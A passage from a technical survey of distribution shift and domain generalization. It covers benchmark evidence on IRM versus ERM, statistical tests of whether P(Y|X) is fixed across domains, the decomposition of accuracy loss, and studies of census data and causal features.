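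Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

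However, a benchmark can lack the pattern without testing for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated, and that larger datasets may make this worse. Choosing benchmarks only because they lack accuracy on the line could therefore favour noisy datasets. It would also leave out the shifts where using every correlation is right, so the results could not show how often invariance is useful.

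### Failures within a target domain

A target domain can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which the better source models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such examples:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source domains.
2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which source accuracy and target accuracy have the most negative correlation.
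4. Check the correlation using models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found in each target with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Target data | Examples in target | Examples in subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
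| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across the whole target and −0.60 within the subset. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero among the examples that models misclassified most often, so the procedure was not simply selecting difficult or mislabelled images.

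These results weaken the claim that harmful shortcuts are rare. But the search selects subsets for the pattern it reports, so they are weaker evidence than patient groups defined in advance. A negative correlation also does not identify the feature responsible or show that IRM would do better on the patients in these subsets.

### Rankings when the shortcut changes

Performance differs more clearly between methods on datasets built around a shortcut whose relationship to the label changes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on Waterbirds, CelebA (a dataset of celebrity faces) and Colored MNIST, with very little unlabelled target data. Most existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of DANN and similar methods to matching the distributions of all features,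 including the spurious ones. Its own method, which trains for a range of plausible target distributions, improved on ERM's target accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. These results therefore support some approaches to robustness, but not distribution matching.

The size of the training set matters as well. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST where the shapes are a much more reliable guide to the label than in the original:

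| Training images | ERM | IRM | Model trained on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With four times as much data, IRM's lead over ERM fell from three points to one. This fits Li's analysis of shortcuts, because more images let the network recognise the shapes more accurately, which makes colour less useful. More data cannot have this effect in the original Colored MNIST, where the flipped labels limit how accurately the shapes can predict the label.

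The same paper suggests why success on these datasets may not carry over to DomainBed. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds each have a simple spurious signal that changes strongly. DomainBed-style shifts can be subtle and involve many features at once, which makes the spurious features harder to separate out. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation, since IRM needs more source domains as the number of spurious features grows.

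### What an average can show

Under target validation in DomainBed, IRM's average accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, at 69.2% against 68.9%. This difference combines a gain of 11.7 points on Colored MNIST with an average loss of 1.8 points on the other six datasets. IRM would have been clearly ahead with one more dataset like Colored MNIST and clearly behind without Colored MNIST.

A method's average gain depends on which datasets are chosen. Suppose a method gains 12 points where its assumption holds and loses two where it does not. If the assumption holds in one of seven datasets, the average gain is zero. If it holds in three, the average gain is four points.

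DomainBed's average is therefore good evidence for starting with ERM if an engineer knows nothing about the coming shift and believes that the benchmark's mix of shifts resembles the mix in practice. An engineer who knows that hospital B has removed a printed marker cannot learn from the average whether an invariance method would help there. A large gain on one dataset also doesn't justify using the method elsewhere without evidence that its assumption holds there too.

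Results for each type of shift are more useful for that decision. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates two dimensions of shift and observes that each new algorithm was claimed to beat its predecessors on a particular kind of benchmark. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2025) train a model to predict which algorithm to use for a given dataset, and report that it learns non-trivial rules about when existing algorithms apply.

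### A proposal for language models

Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM and DomainBed papers, acknowledged in November 2026 that there was limited evidence that IRM is better than ERM. He partly blames how little information a label contains. A yes-or-no diagnosis provides at most one bit, which is rarely enough to tell whether a model used the shadow or the marker.

He expects language models to offer a better opportunity because their answers can include reasoning. In his proposed test, the domain E becomes the context of a question, such as a persona, a discipline or a language. The model first suggests contexts that might change the answer, then answers the question in each one. In response to a final prompt, it states what all the answers have in common. For a list of symptoms, the contexts might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers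 have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Developers could also train the model on the common answer.

This differs from the established technique self-consistency, which samples several answers in one context and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz recognises that contexts generated by one model are not independent, so they cannot expose errors present throughout its training data. Too many contexts could also leave a common answer with no useful content, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper reports no experiment on the procedure.

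Richer outputs would not solve every problem with IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM needs a minimum number of source domains even with unlimited data from each, so this requirement does not come from too little information per example. The proposed test also lacks the true labels that IRM relies on. It checks only whether the answers agree, so a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis in every context would pass.

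## Statistical tests of whether the label relation is the same across domains

An engineer who has some diagnoses from hospital B can test the fixed-conditional assumption instead of guessing from benchmark scores. A well-chosen test can give strong evidence that the relation between scan and disease has changed, but evidence that it has not is harder to get, because a small sample, an unsuitable test or too little overlap can hide a change.

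### The hypothesis and the data it needs

The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of E given X, so that P(Y|X) is the same at every hospital. A test rejects this hypothesis when the data would be improbable if it were true. Its level is the highest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, usually set at 5%, and its power is the probability of rejecting a false one. Each version of the assumption needs its own test:

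| Hypothesis | Data needed from every domain |
|---|---|
| Y independent of E given X | Inputs and labels |
| Y independent of E given φ(X) | Inputs and labels of patients who were not used to train φ |
| Y independent of E given X and G | Inputs, labels and groups, with similar inputs from the same group in each domain |

Tests of these hypotheses can give different results. Suppose that, among patients with the same scan, men have a higher risk than women, and the share of men among those patients changes between hospitals. With a large enough sample, a test will reject the hypothesis in the first row even if the one in the last row is true. The middle hypothesis is often the most practical to test. For example, if φ(X) is a model's risk score, the test checks whether patients with the same score are equally likely to be sick at both hospitals.

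### Why labels from the target are necessary

No number of unlabelled scans from B can determine its labels or test the assumption. Suppose half of A's scans show a shadow, everyone with a shadow is sick, and everyone else is healthy. Suppose also that two target hospitals, B₁ and B₂, have the same distribution of scans as A. A's rule holds at B₁, but at B₂ the patients with shadows are healthy and the others are sick.

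The target scans have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that uses only those scans rejects equally often in both. If it wrongly rejects for B₁ at most 5% of the time, it also detects the reversal at B₂ at most 5% of the time.

The argument also works when hospital B's scans have a different distribution from A's. The labels of B's scans could still follow A's probabilities wherever the two hospitals' scans overlap, so unlabelled scans can never rule out a fixed P(Y|X). They can sometimes rule out a fixed P(X|Y), for example when it would imply a negative disease rate, but they cannot prove that P(X|Y) is fixed.

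### How many labels a test needs

The simplest test compares patients with identical inputs. Suppose that, among patients with a certain kind of shadow, 30 of 100 are sick at A and 40 of 100 at B. The pooled rate is 0.35, and the usual test statistic is

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 · 0.65 · (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.5.

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so it does not reject here. With 400 patients per hospital and the same two rates, z is about 3.0, so the test rejects.

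If the true rates are 0.30 and 0.40, the test has a power of about 32% with 100 patients per hospital, so it misses the ten-point change about two times in three. With 400 per hospital, the power is about 84%. A confidence interval is more informative than the test result alone. With 100 patients per hospital, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, which includes both no change and a very large one.

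Testing many kinds of scan requires even more patients. With 20 kinds, a standard correction that keeps the overall significance level at 5% requires a z of about 3.02 for each kind, so even a test with 400 patients per kind at each hospital would narrowly fail to detect the change.

### No test works for every continuous input

Two real scans are almost never identical, so a test has to compare patients whose scans are only similar. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this cannot work without further assumptions. When the conditioning variable is continuous, any test that rejects with probability at most α under every distribution that satisfies conditional independence also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution that violates it. The theorem holds for any sample size, and it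 covers the comparison of two conditional distributions because E can indicate the hospital.

As an informal example, let X be the brightness of a spot, recorded to unlimited precision, and suppose that a given brightness means a higher risk at hospital B than at hospital A. Now suppose we change the 20th decimal digit of each measurement to be even for healthy patients and odd for sick ones. Then X determines the label by the same rule at both hospitals, so P(Y|X) is the same at both. A test that ignores the 20th digit cannot distinguish the altered data from the original. If it usually rejects the hypothesis of equal P(Y|X) on the original data, it also usually rejects it on the altered data, where it is true. A test that uses the 20th digit has the same problem when a later digit is altered instead.

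No disease works like this, and a test that assumes risk changes smoothly with brightness need not account for it. Testing can therefore still be useful, but the theorem implies that every useful test relies on some such assumption. Digital scans have finitely many possible values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but much the same problem arises in practice because there are far more possible scans than patients.

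Shah and Peters recommend tests whose assumptions are easy to judge, and propose one called the generalised covariance measure. Here, E is 0 at A and 1 at B, and two regressions predict Y and E from X. The method multiplies each patient's two prediction errors and tests whether the average product is zero. Its main requirement is that the product of the regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of Y and E given X shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of patients. With 10,000 patients, mean squared errors well below 0.01 in each regression would be small enough.

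This test cannot detect every change. If a share π of the patients with scan x come from B, the expected product for those patients is

π(1 − π) · [P_B(Y=1|x) − P_A(Y=1|x)].

The test averages the change in risk over all scans, so a ten-point rise for one kind of scan can cancel out a ten-point fall for another, equally common kind.

### Comparing prediction errors across domains

The stability tests in invariant causal prediction require a stronger assumption, that the label is a linear function of the chosen inputs plus noise. Peters and colleagues give two versions. The first fits a regression to all hospitals but one, predicts the labels at the held-out hospital, and checks whether the errors are larger than sampling variation would explain. The second fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the errors at each hospital with those at the other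 hospitals. It is faster but ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

A linear test can reject the right features when the true relation is curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example that simplifies to

Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + N₁
X₂ = X₁² + N₁ + N₂.

As before, X₁ could be exposure, Y severity and X₂ the blood marker. N₁ and N₂ are independent, normally distributed noise terms with equal variance, and only the distribution of exposure differs between hospitals. Since X₁ is the direct cause, P(Y|X₁) is the same in every hospital. But a straight line fitted to X₁ misses part of the curve, so its errors depend on X₁. The distribution of the errors therefore differs between hospitals, and with enough data the test rejects X₁.

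With both inputs, the equations give the linear relation Y = X₁ + ½X₂ + ½(N₁ − N₂). The noise term is independent of X₁ and X₂, so the test keeps the pair. The pair is stable here, but because the test has rejected X₁ alone, invariant causal prediction wrongly reports the marker as a cause.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six tests that allow for curves. Three of them are easy to describe:

- Predict the label from X_S, with and without the hospital as an extra input. If the relation is fixed, knowing the hospital should not improve the predictions.
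- Predict the hospital from X_S, with and without the label. Again, the extra input should not help.
- Fit one flexible model to the pooled data and compare the distribution of its errors across hospitals.

The last of these tests was quite robust across many different simulations. It was hard to achieve high power with any of the six when the label had more than two direct causes.

However, comparing whole error distributions is unsuitable for yes-or-no labels. If most of A's scans are ambiguous and most of B's are clear, the errors vary more at A even when P(Y|X) is the same at both, and the test may reject for that reason alone. For such labels, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing only the average errors. This avoids the false rejection, but opposite changes can again cancel out.

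### Ranking target patients among source patients

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, developed a test that can use almost any classifier and does not assume a particular form for P(Y|X). It requires labelled patients from both hospitals and overlapping inputs:

1. Set aside some patients from each hospital and train two classifiers to identify the hospital, one from X alone and the other from X and Y. Together they give estimates of the ratio V = P_A(y|x)/P_B(y|x) and of the weight P_B(x)/P_A(x).
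2. Give each of K remaining patients from B a separate batch of m patients from A.
3. Find where the B patient's V ranks in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patients from A count according to their weights, which corrects for the difference in inputs.
4. Reject if √(12K) · (½ − average rank) is above 1.64.

If P(Y|X) is fixed, the ranks are spread evenly and average ½. If it has changed, B's patients tend to have labels more typical of B, so their values of V are lower and the average rank falls below ½.

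In the earlier example, the shadow means a 30% chance of disease at A and 40% at B, so V is 0.75 for sick patients and about 1.17 for healthy ones. If every scan shows this shadow and the batches are large, the average rank is 0.45. For K = 100 the test statistic is about 1.7, just enough to reject. But training the classifiers uses most of B's labels. Hu and Lei recommend ranking only about n/log n of B's n labelled patients, so ranking 100 would require about 650 labelled patients.

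The false-alarm rate depends on the accuracy of the weights but not on that of V. This is useful because estimating the weights requires no diagnoses, so a hospital with many unlabelled scans can save its labels for estimating V. Poor weights can be disastrous, though. In one simulation the hypothesis was true and each batch had 50 patients:

| Labelled target cases | False rejections, logistic regression | False rejections, random forest |
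|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 100% |

The random forest's weights improved as the sample grew, but K also grew, from 38 to 588, and with so many ranks the test could detect the remaining errors in the weights. With logistic regression, the test had good power. When the label's average differed between the domains by half the standard deviation of the noise, it detected the change 75% of the time with 200 target cases and 98% with 500.

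The choice of classifier can also reverse the conclusion on real data. Hu and Lei split measurements of aircraft-wing noise into two groups by air speed and removed speed from the inputs. With batches of five, the median p-value over 1,000 random splits was 0.000 with logistic regression and 0.413 with a neural network. They trusted the network more because it misidentified the group for 8% of observations, compared with 20% for logistic regression.

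Hu and Lei had moved about 7% of the observations into the opposite group to create some overlap, and even a perfect rule for the original split would misidentify those. The network's error was hardly higher, so the two groups probably overlapped little apart from the moved observations. The high p-value is therefore weak evidence that the relation was the same. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends the test by localizing the p-values but keeps similar regularity assumptions.

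### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Rejecting the hypothesis that the label relation is the same across domains does not show how much the change affects a particular model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) estimates how much of a drop in accuracy comes from different inputs and how much from a different label relation. The method needs enough labelled target data to evaluate the model, but does not need enough to train a new one.

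Suppose a model has these error rates:

| Patients | Share at A | Error at A | Share at B | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 5% | 0 | – |
| Middle-aged | 50% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| Old | 0 | – | 50% | 40% |

The overall error rate rises from 10% at A to 30% at B. Only middle-aged patients occur at both hospitals, so only they can show whether the label relation affects the error. The decomposition goes from A to B in three steps:

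- Keeping only A's middle-aged patients raises the error from 10% to 15%. These five points come from the inputs.
- Replacing them with B's middle-aged patients raises it from 15% to 20%. These five points come from the label relation.
- Adding B's old patients raises it from 20% to 30%. These ten points come from the inputs.

The label relation among old patients may also have changed, but A has no old patients to compare with, so the method attributes their whole contribution to the inputs. If the hospitals had no kind of patient in common, the middle step would be undefined.

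In real data, the domains overlap to varying degrees. Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution proportional to P_A(x)P_B(x)/(P_A(x) + P_B(x)), which is largest for inputs frequent in both domains. They train a classifier to identify the domain and give the most weight to cases whose domain it cannot predict confidently. Other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions.

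The next table gives their results as accuracy lost, in percentage points. The employment models use US census data to predict whether someone has a job, and the satellite models classify land use.

| Model and shift | Inputs, source to shared | Label relation | Inputs, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
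| Satellite images, ERM | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the inputs to the model trained in West Virginia. Education affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to the label relation, with a standard error of about one point. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on people up to 25, almost the whole drop came from older people. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

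In the satellite experiment, the source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the mix of regions also differs. The decomposition uses each model's features φ(X) instead of X. The total drop was almost the same for both models, but with DANN the part due to changed inputs was about 5.7 points smaller and the part due to a changed P(Y|φ(X)) was 5.3 points larger. The theory of distribution matching predicts this when matched features do not keep the same relation to the label.

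The 5.3 points attributed to the label relation may also reflect a weak domain classifier. Cai and colleagues used logistic regression to identify the domain, but DANN trains its features to make the domain hard to identify. If logistic regression cannot detect differences that remain in the features, every case gets nearly the same weight, and the method attributes almost the whole drop to the label relation. A stronger domain classifier would show how much of the 5.3 points is due to the label relation.

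A middle term of zero does not show that the label relation is fixed either. Suppose a model predicts disease for every scan with a shadow and health for every clear scan, and the two kinds of scan are equally common. If the chance of disease falls from 70% to 60% for scans with a shadow and from 20% to 10% for clear scans, the model's error rises by 10 percentage points on the first kind and falls by 10 on the second, so the changes cancel out.

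### Bounds with separately estimated shifts

Chen and Xia use their optimal transport definitions to bound the target error without requiring overlap. When the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, their bound is

ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + L · S_cov + S_con.

S_cov is the transport distance between the two input distributions, and L is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance. S_con is the concept shift, the average difference between the label distributions of the inputs that the transport plan pairs. Both shifts can be estimated from labelled samples, unlike λ in the Ben-David bound.

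Samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can look far apart, so Chen and Xia split each hospital's sample in half and use the distance between the halves to correct the estimate of S_cov. To estimate S_con, they average the differences between the labels of paired patients.

S_con can be positive even when P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, so it does not test whether P(Y|X) is fixed. Suppose a 1 cm shadow means a 20% chance of disease at both hospitals and a 2 cm shadow means 40%. A's patients are split evenly between the two sizes, and all of B's have 2 cm shadows. Half of the pairs then match a 1 cm shadow at A with a 2 cm shadow at B. The risks in those pairs differ by 0.2, so S_con is 0.1. The change in shadow size therefore contributes to both terms of the bound.

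The estimated concept shift is higher still, at about 0.46, even though S_con is 0.1 and P(Y|X) does not change. This is because a pair's labels can disagree by chance even when the two patients have the same risk, and in this example they disagree 46% of the time. Chen and Xia acknowledge this upward bias and prove that it disappears if the inputs determine the label. The bias is a serious problem for diagnoses that remain uncertain after a scan. An earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), also defines a "point" shift that compares the hospitals at the same input. This is closer to the usual hypothesis, but it requires the hospitals' inputs to overlap.

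Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, treating each of 180 enzyme families as a domain. They trained on 60 families. On the other 120, the bound followed the error closely, and the estimated concept shifts were large. However, they had chosen the 60 families with the smallest error before training, so the other 120 were probably harder for reasons besides the shift. The bound also followed the error on Colored MNIST but was much looser on PACS.

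Anyone with labelled data from B can also measure the model's error there directly, so this bound is mainly useful for suggesting why the error is high. As with the decomposition of accuracy, that explanation applies only to the two domains compared.

### From the tested domains to an unseen one

In domain generalization, engineers can test only whether the relation is the same across the source hospitals. Peters and colleagues proved that adding domains can rule out feature sets that satisfied their hypothesis but cannot add any. With a single domain and normally distributed data, every feature set satisfies the hypothesis. A feature may therefore pass the test simply because the source hospitals are too similar, as the blood marker does when they all use the same kit.

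The number of hospitals matters more here than the number of patients. Suppose the relation is different at 10% of all hospitals, the sources are a random sample of hospitals, and each supplies enough data for a perfect test. The test would then find no exceptions 73% of the time with three source hospitals, and 35% of the time with ten. Ruling out, at the 5% level, that 10% or more of hospitals differ would require 29 source hospitals with no exceptions. Even then, hospital B could be an exception, and real source hospitals are seldom a random sample.

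Choosing φ on the same hospitals weakens the evidence further. A search through many features will find some whose changes are too small to detect. It may also find combinations that are exactly stable at the sources but unstable elsewhere, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' example of two spurious features whose sum looks stable.

Different predictors can also pass the same test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues used United Nations data to predict countries' fertility rates from nine characteristics, with continents as the domains. At the 10% level, their test kept three sets of characteristics, and no characteristic appeared in all three. One set contained only the death rate of children under five, and the other two included infant mortality along with economic variables. The test alone could not show which set would predict best on another continent.

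They also ran a more demanding check, leaving out one continent at a time and using the accepted models to predict how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. Intervals designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time did so for 88% of countries. The figure was 61% for a random forest that used all nine characteristics and 68% for predictions based on the average change on the other continents. The accepted models' intervals were more reliable partly because they combine the ranges of every model that passed, which makes them wider. This is evidence that these relations carry over to a continent left out of training, but with only six continents it gives little information about how often they would fail elsewhere.

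## Evidence from real differences between hospitals, regions and years

Whether a fixed P(Y|X) is a reasonable assumption depends partly on how often real domains violate it. In tables of recorded facts, such as census answers, changes in P(Y|X) seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy between regions. Studies of hospitals have focused more on fairness, which often fails to carry over, and have usually found several distributions changing at once. None of these studies sampled its domains at random from all the places where someone might use a model, so their percentages describe only the datasets they used.

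### Census and traffic records

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a collection of real shifts. Three of its tasks use US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. Two use traffic records to predict whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes and whether a road accident is severe. The domains are states, cities or years.

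For each pair of domains, they trained boosted decision trees in the source and used Cai and colleagues' decomposition to split the loss of accuracy in the target. The table gives their main examples. Its last column shows how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy across 22 methods with 200 settings each, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Task | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
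|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
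| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by sampling mostly younger Californians for the source and mostly older ones for the target. Among the natural shifts in the table, only the one between years was mainly a change in the inputs. The age and year shifts also have the highest R². When P(Y|X) changed more, a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy much less well, and the ranking of methods varied between pairs.

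The paper's summary figure, which covers pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, is less clear. According to the introduction, a changed P(Y|X) was the main cause in 80% of these pairs, but the results section gives 87.2%. Both passages count 169 such pairs. But 169 is also the number of *possible* pairs in the six natural settings that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate, and in one of those settings, New York from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. The number of qualifying pairs must therefore be smaller than 169.

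Both percentages are large majorities, but the pairs are far from independent, because 163 of the 169 possible pairs have California, Mississippi or Nebraska as their source. In a 2025 revision with eight datasets and 172 pairs, Liu and colleagues again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

In five datasets popular in fairness research, by contrast, the relation learned from one demographic group largely held for another. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group in each dataset, for example white men, and tested it on the smallest, for example non-white women. They then compared its error with that of the best model trained on the smallest group. Errors of 12% and 10%, for example, would give an excess of 20%. The excess was small in all five datasets. Tests that use only such data will rarely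 include a large change in P(Y|X).

### Adding a missing variable

Liu and colleagues examined the performance loss between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted an income model to each place, giving more weight to the kinds of people found in both places, and used a small decision tree to find the groups on which the two models disagreed most. One such group was college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, law and education. Adding 250 labelled people from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Ricans did.

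Many of these jobs depend on communication, so Liu and colleagues went back to the census and added each person's proficiency in English:

| Inputs | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% |

The new variable cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1 but barely changed accuracy in California, the source, so an engineer choosing inputs by source accuracy would have had little reason to include it. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so which variable is missing depends on the target.

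This does not prove that language explains the difference in incomes. If Californians with limited English tend to earn less, a model trained there will predict low incomes for many Spanish-speaking Puerto Ricans. Those predictions could be right even if incomes in Puerto Rico are low for reasons unrelated to language. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

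### 7,650 pairs of domains

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the three census tasks to every ordered pair of 51 places, giving 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total. It also reports that the losses come mainly from changes in P(Y|X). However, its charts of the decomposition show only the 500 pairs per task where that part of the loss was largest, which almost guarantees that it will look dominant. Because each place appears in 100 pairs per task, one unusual place can affect many results.

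They mainly asked whether a language model's general knowledge could reduce the damage. They wrote each person's record as text, in sentences such as "The age is 40". A language model turned the text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network predicted the label from those numbers. In some runs, they fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled records from the target.

The next table shows how often this approach beat every method that used the original data table. It counts only pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one point of F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

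| Task | Embeddings best, no fine-tuning | Embeddings best, fine-tuned on 32 people |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Even the runs without fine-tuning used 32 labelled target examples to choose their settings, so they do not test domain generalization. Fine-tuning helped most where P(Y|X) had changed most. On the insurance task, it raised the F1 score by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the largest changes in P(Y|X).

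An embedding is a function of the recorded inputs, so it cannot add information about a person that is missing from the table. If different records get different embeddings, P(Y|φ(X)) changes exactly as much as P(Y|X). The gains must therefore come from the network learning a better rule from the source data, or needing fewer target labels to correct that rule.

Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy, with mixed results. This is unsurprising, because each model was trained on a single state and so saw the same description for every person in its training data. The network therefore could not learn how differences between economies affect the label.

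### Why photographs labelled by people may be different

Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less often in image datasets. Someone who labels a photograph as a dog or a cat usually sees only the photograph, so the label depends on little besides the image and the labeller's habits. P(Y|X) then stays fixed unless labellers in different domains apply different standards.

A census record does not determine income in this way. The income task has nine inputs, and two people with the same nine values can earn very different amounts because of local wages, their employers or other unrecorded circumstances. If those circumstances differ between states, P(Y|X) differs too.

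This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by decomposing losses on images. It fits an earlier result from Cai and colleagues, who found that almost none of ERM's loss on the satellite images they studied came from a change in how labels depend on inputs.

The distinction is about where labels come from. Medical scans do not fit clearly on either side, because some of their labels depend mainly on the image and others on biopsies or blood results.

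### Causal features compared with all features

If P(Y|X) often changes in tables, one might try to restore stability by keeping only the label's causes. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift. Nastl and Hardt used published research and the advice of a medical practitioner to sort each task's features. For predicting diabetes, the result was:

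| Category | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or plausibly affects the label, even if the label may also affect it | Obesity, diet, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

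The study trained many kinds of model on each feature set and chose their settings using source data. In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the best accuracy in both the source and the target, within statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those using the smaller causal set in every task.

Causal features did not reduce the *loss* of accuracy between domains either. The loss was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks. Using only causal features made it smaller in just one task, hospital mortality, because the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Models with only causal features made similarly near-constant predictions in seven of the 16 tasks.

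The sizes of the feature sets help explain this. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classified only five of 7,491 features as causal, which may contain too little information for a useful prediction at any hospital. The arguably causal sets were sometimes almost as large as the full set. For sepsis, the arguably causal set contained 39 of the 40 features, so comparing it with the full set is a weak test of the value of causal selection.

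In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the label), adding them to the causal or arguably causal features also improved target accuracy. Used alone, however, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

Automatic methods did not fix the causal approach's poor results. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could compare them, IRM and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

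Nastl and Hardt also checked whether the result depended on how they had classified the features. They removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of the features per task. Smaller sets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. The sets that did so all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception is not evidence for causal selection.

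Nastl and Hardt explain why using all the features works by observing that if each domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier is the same in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on X, which is covariate shift with full overlap. Weights that depend on the label can change the best prediction. If 40% of people with certain inputs have the disease, doubling the weight of those with the disease raises the figure to 57%.

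### The reply and what each side shows

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed. They looked at the three tasks where using only causal features had done worst compared with using all features. Some of the largest changes were for features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as birthplace and race for predicting income, and age for predicting public insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed.

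Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that unrecorded variables confounded the relations. If the plots show one feature at a time, a genuine cause's relation to the label could also have changed because another cause became more or less common. The causal theory guarantees stability only when the model includes all the relevant causes.

They also simulated a label with the equation Y = aX₁ + s·bR + noise, where X₁ is the "causal" feature, R stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. With all the features, a model did better when s stayed at 1 and worse when it became −1. The result depends on the size of the change. If a and b are 1, R is a single feature, and all three terms on the right are independent with variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

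| s in the target | All features | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
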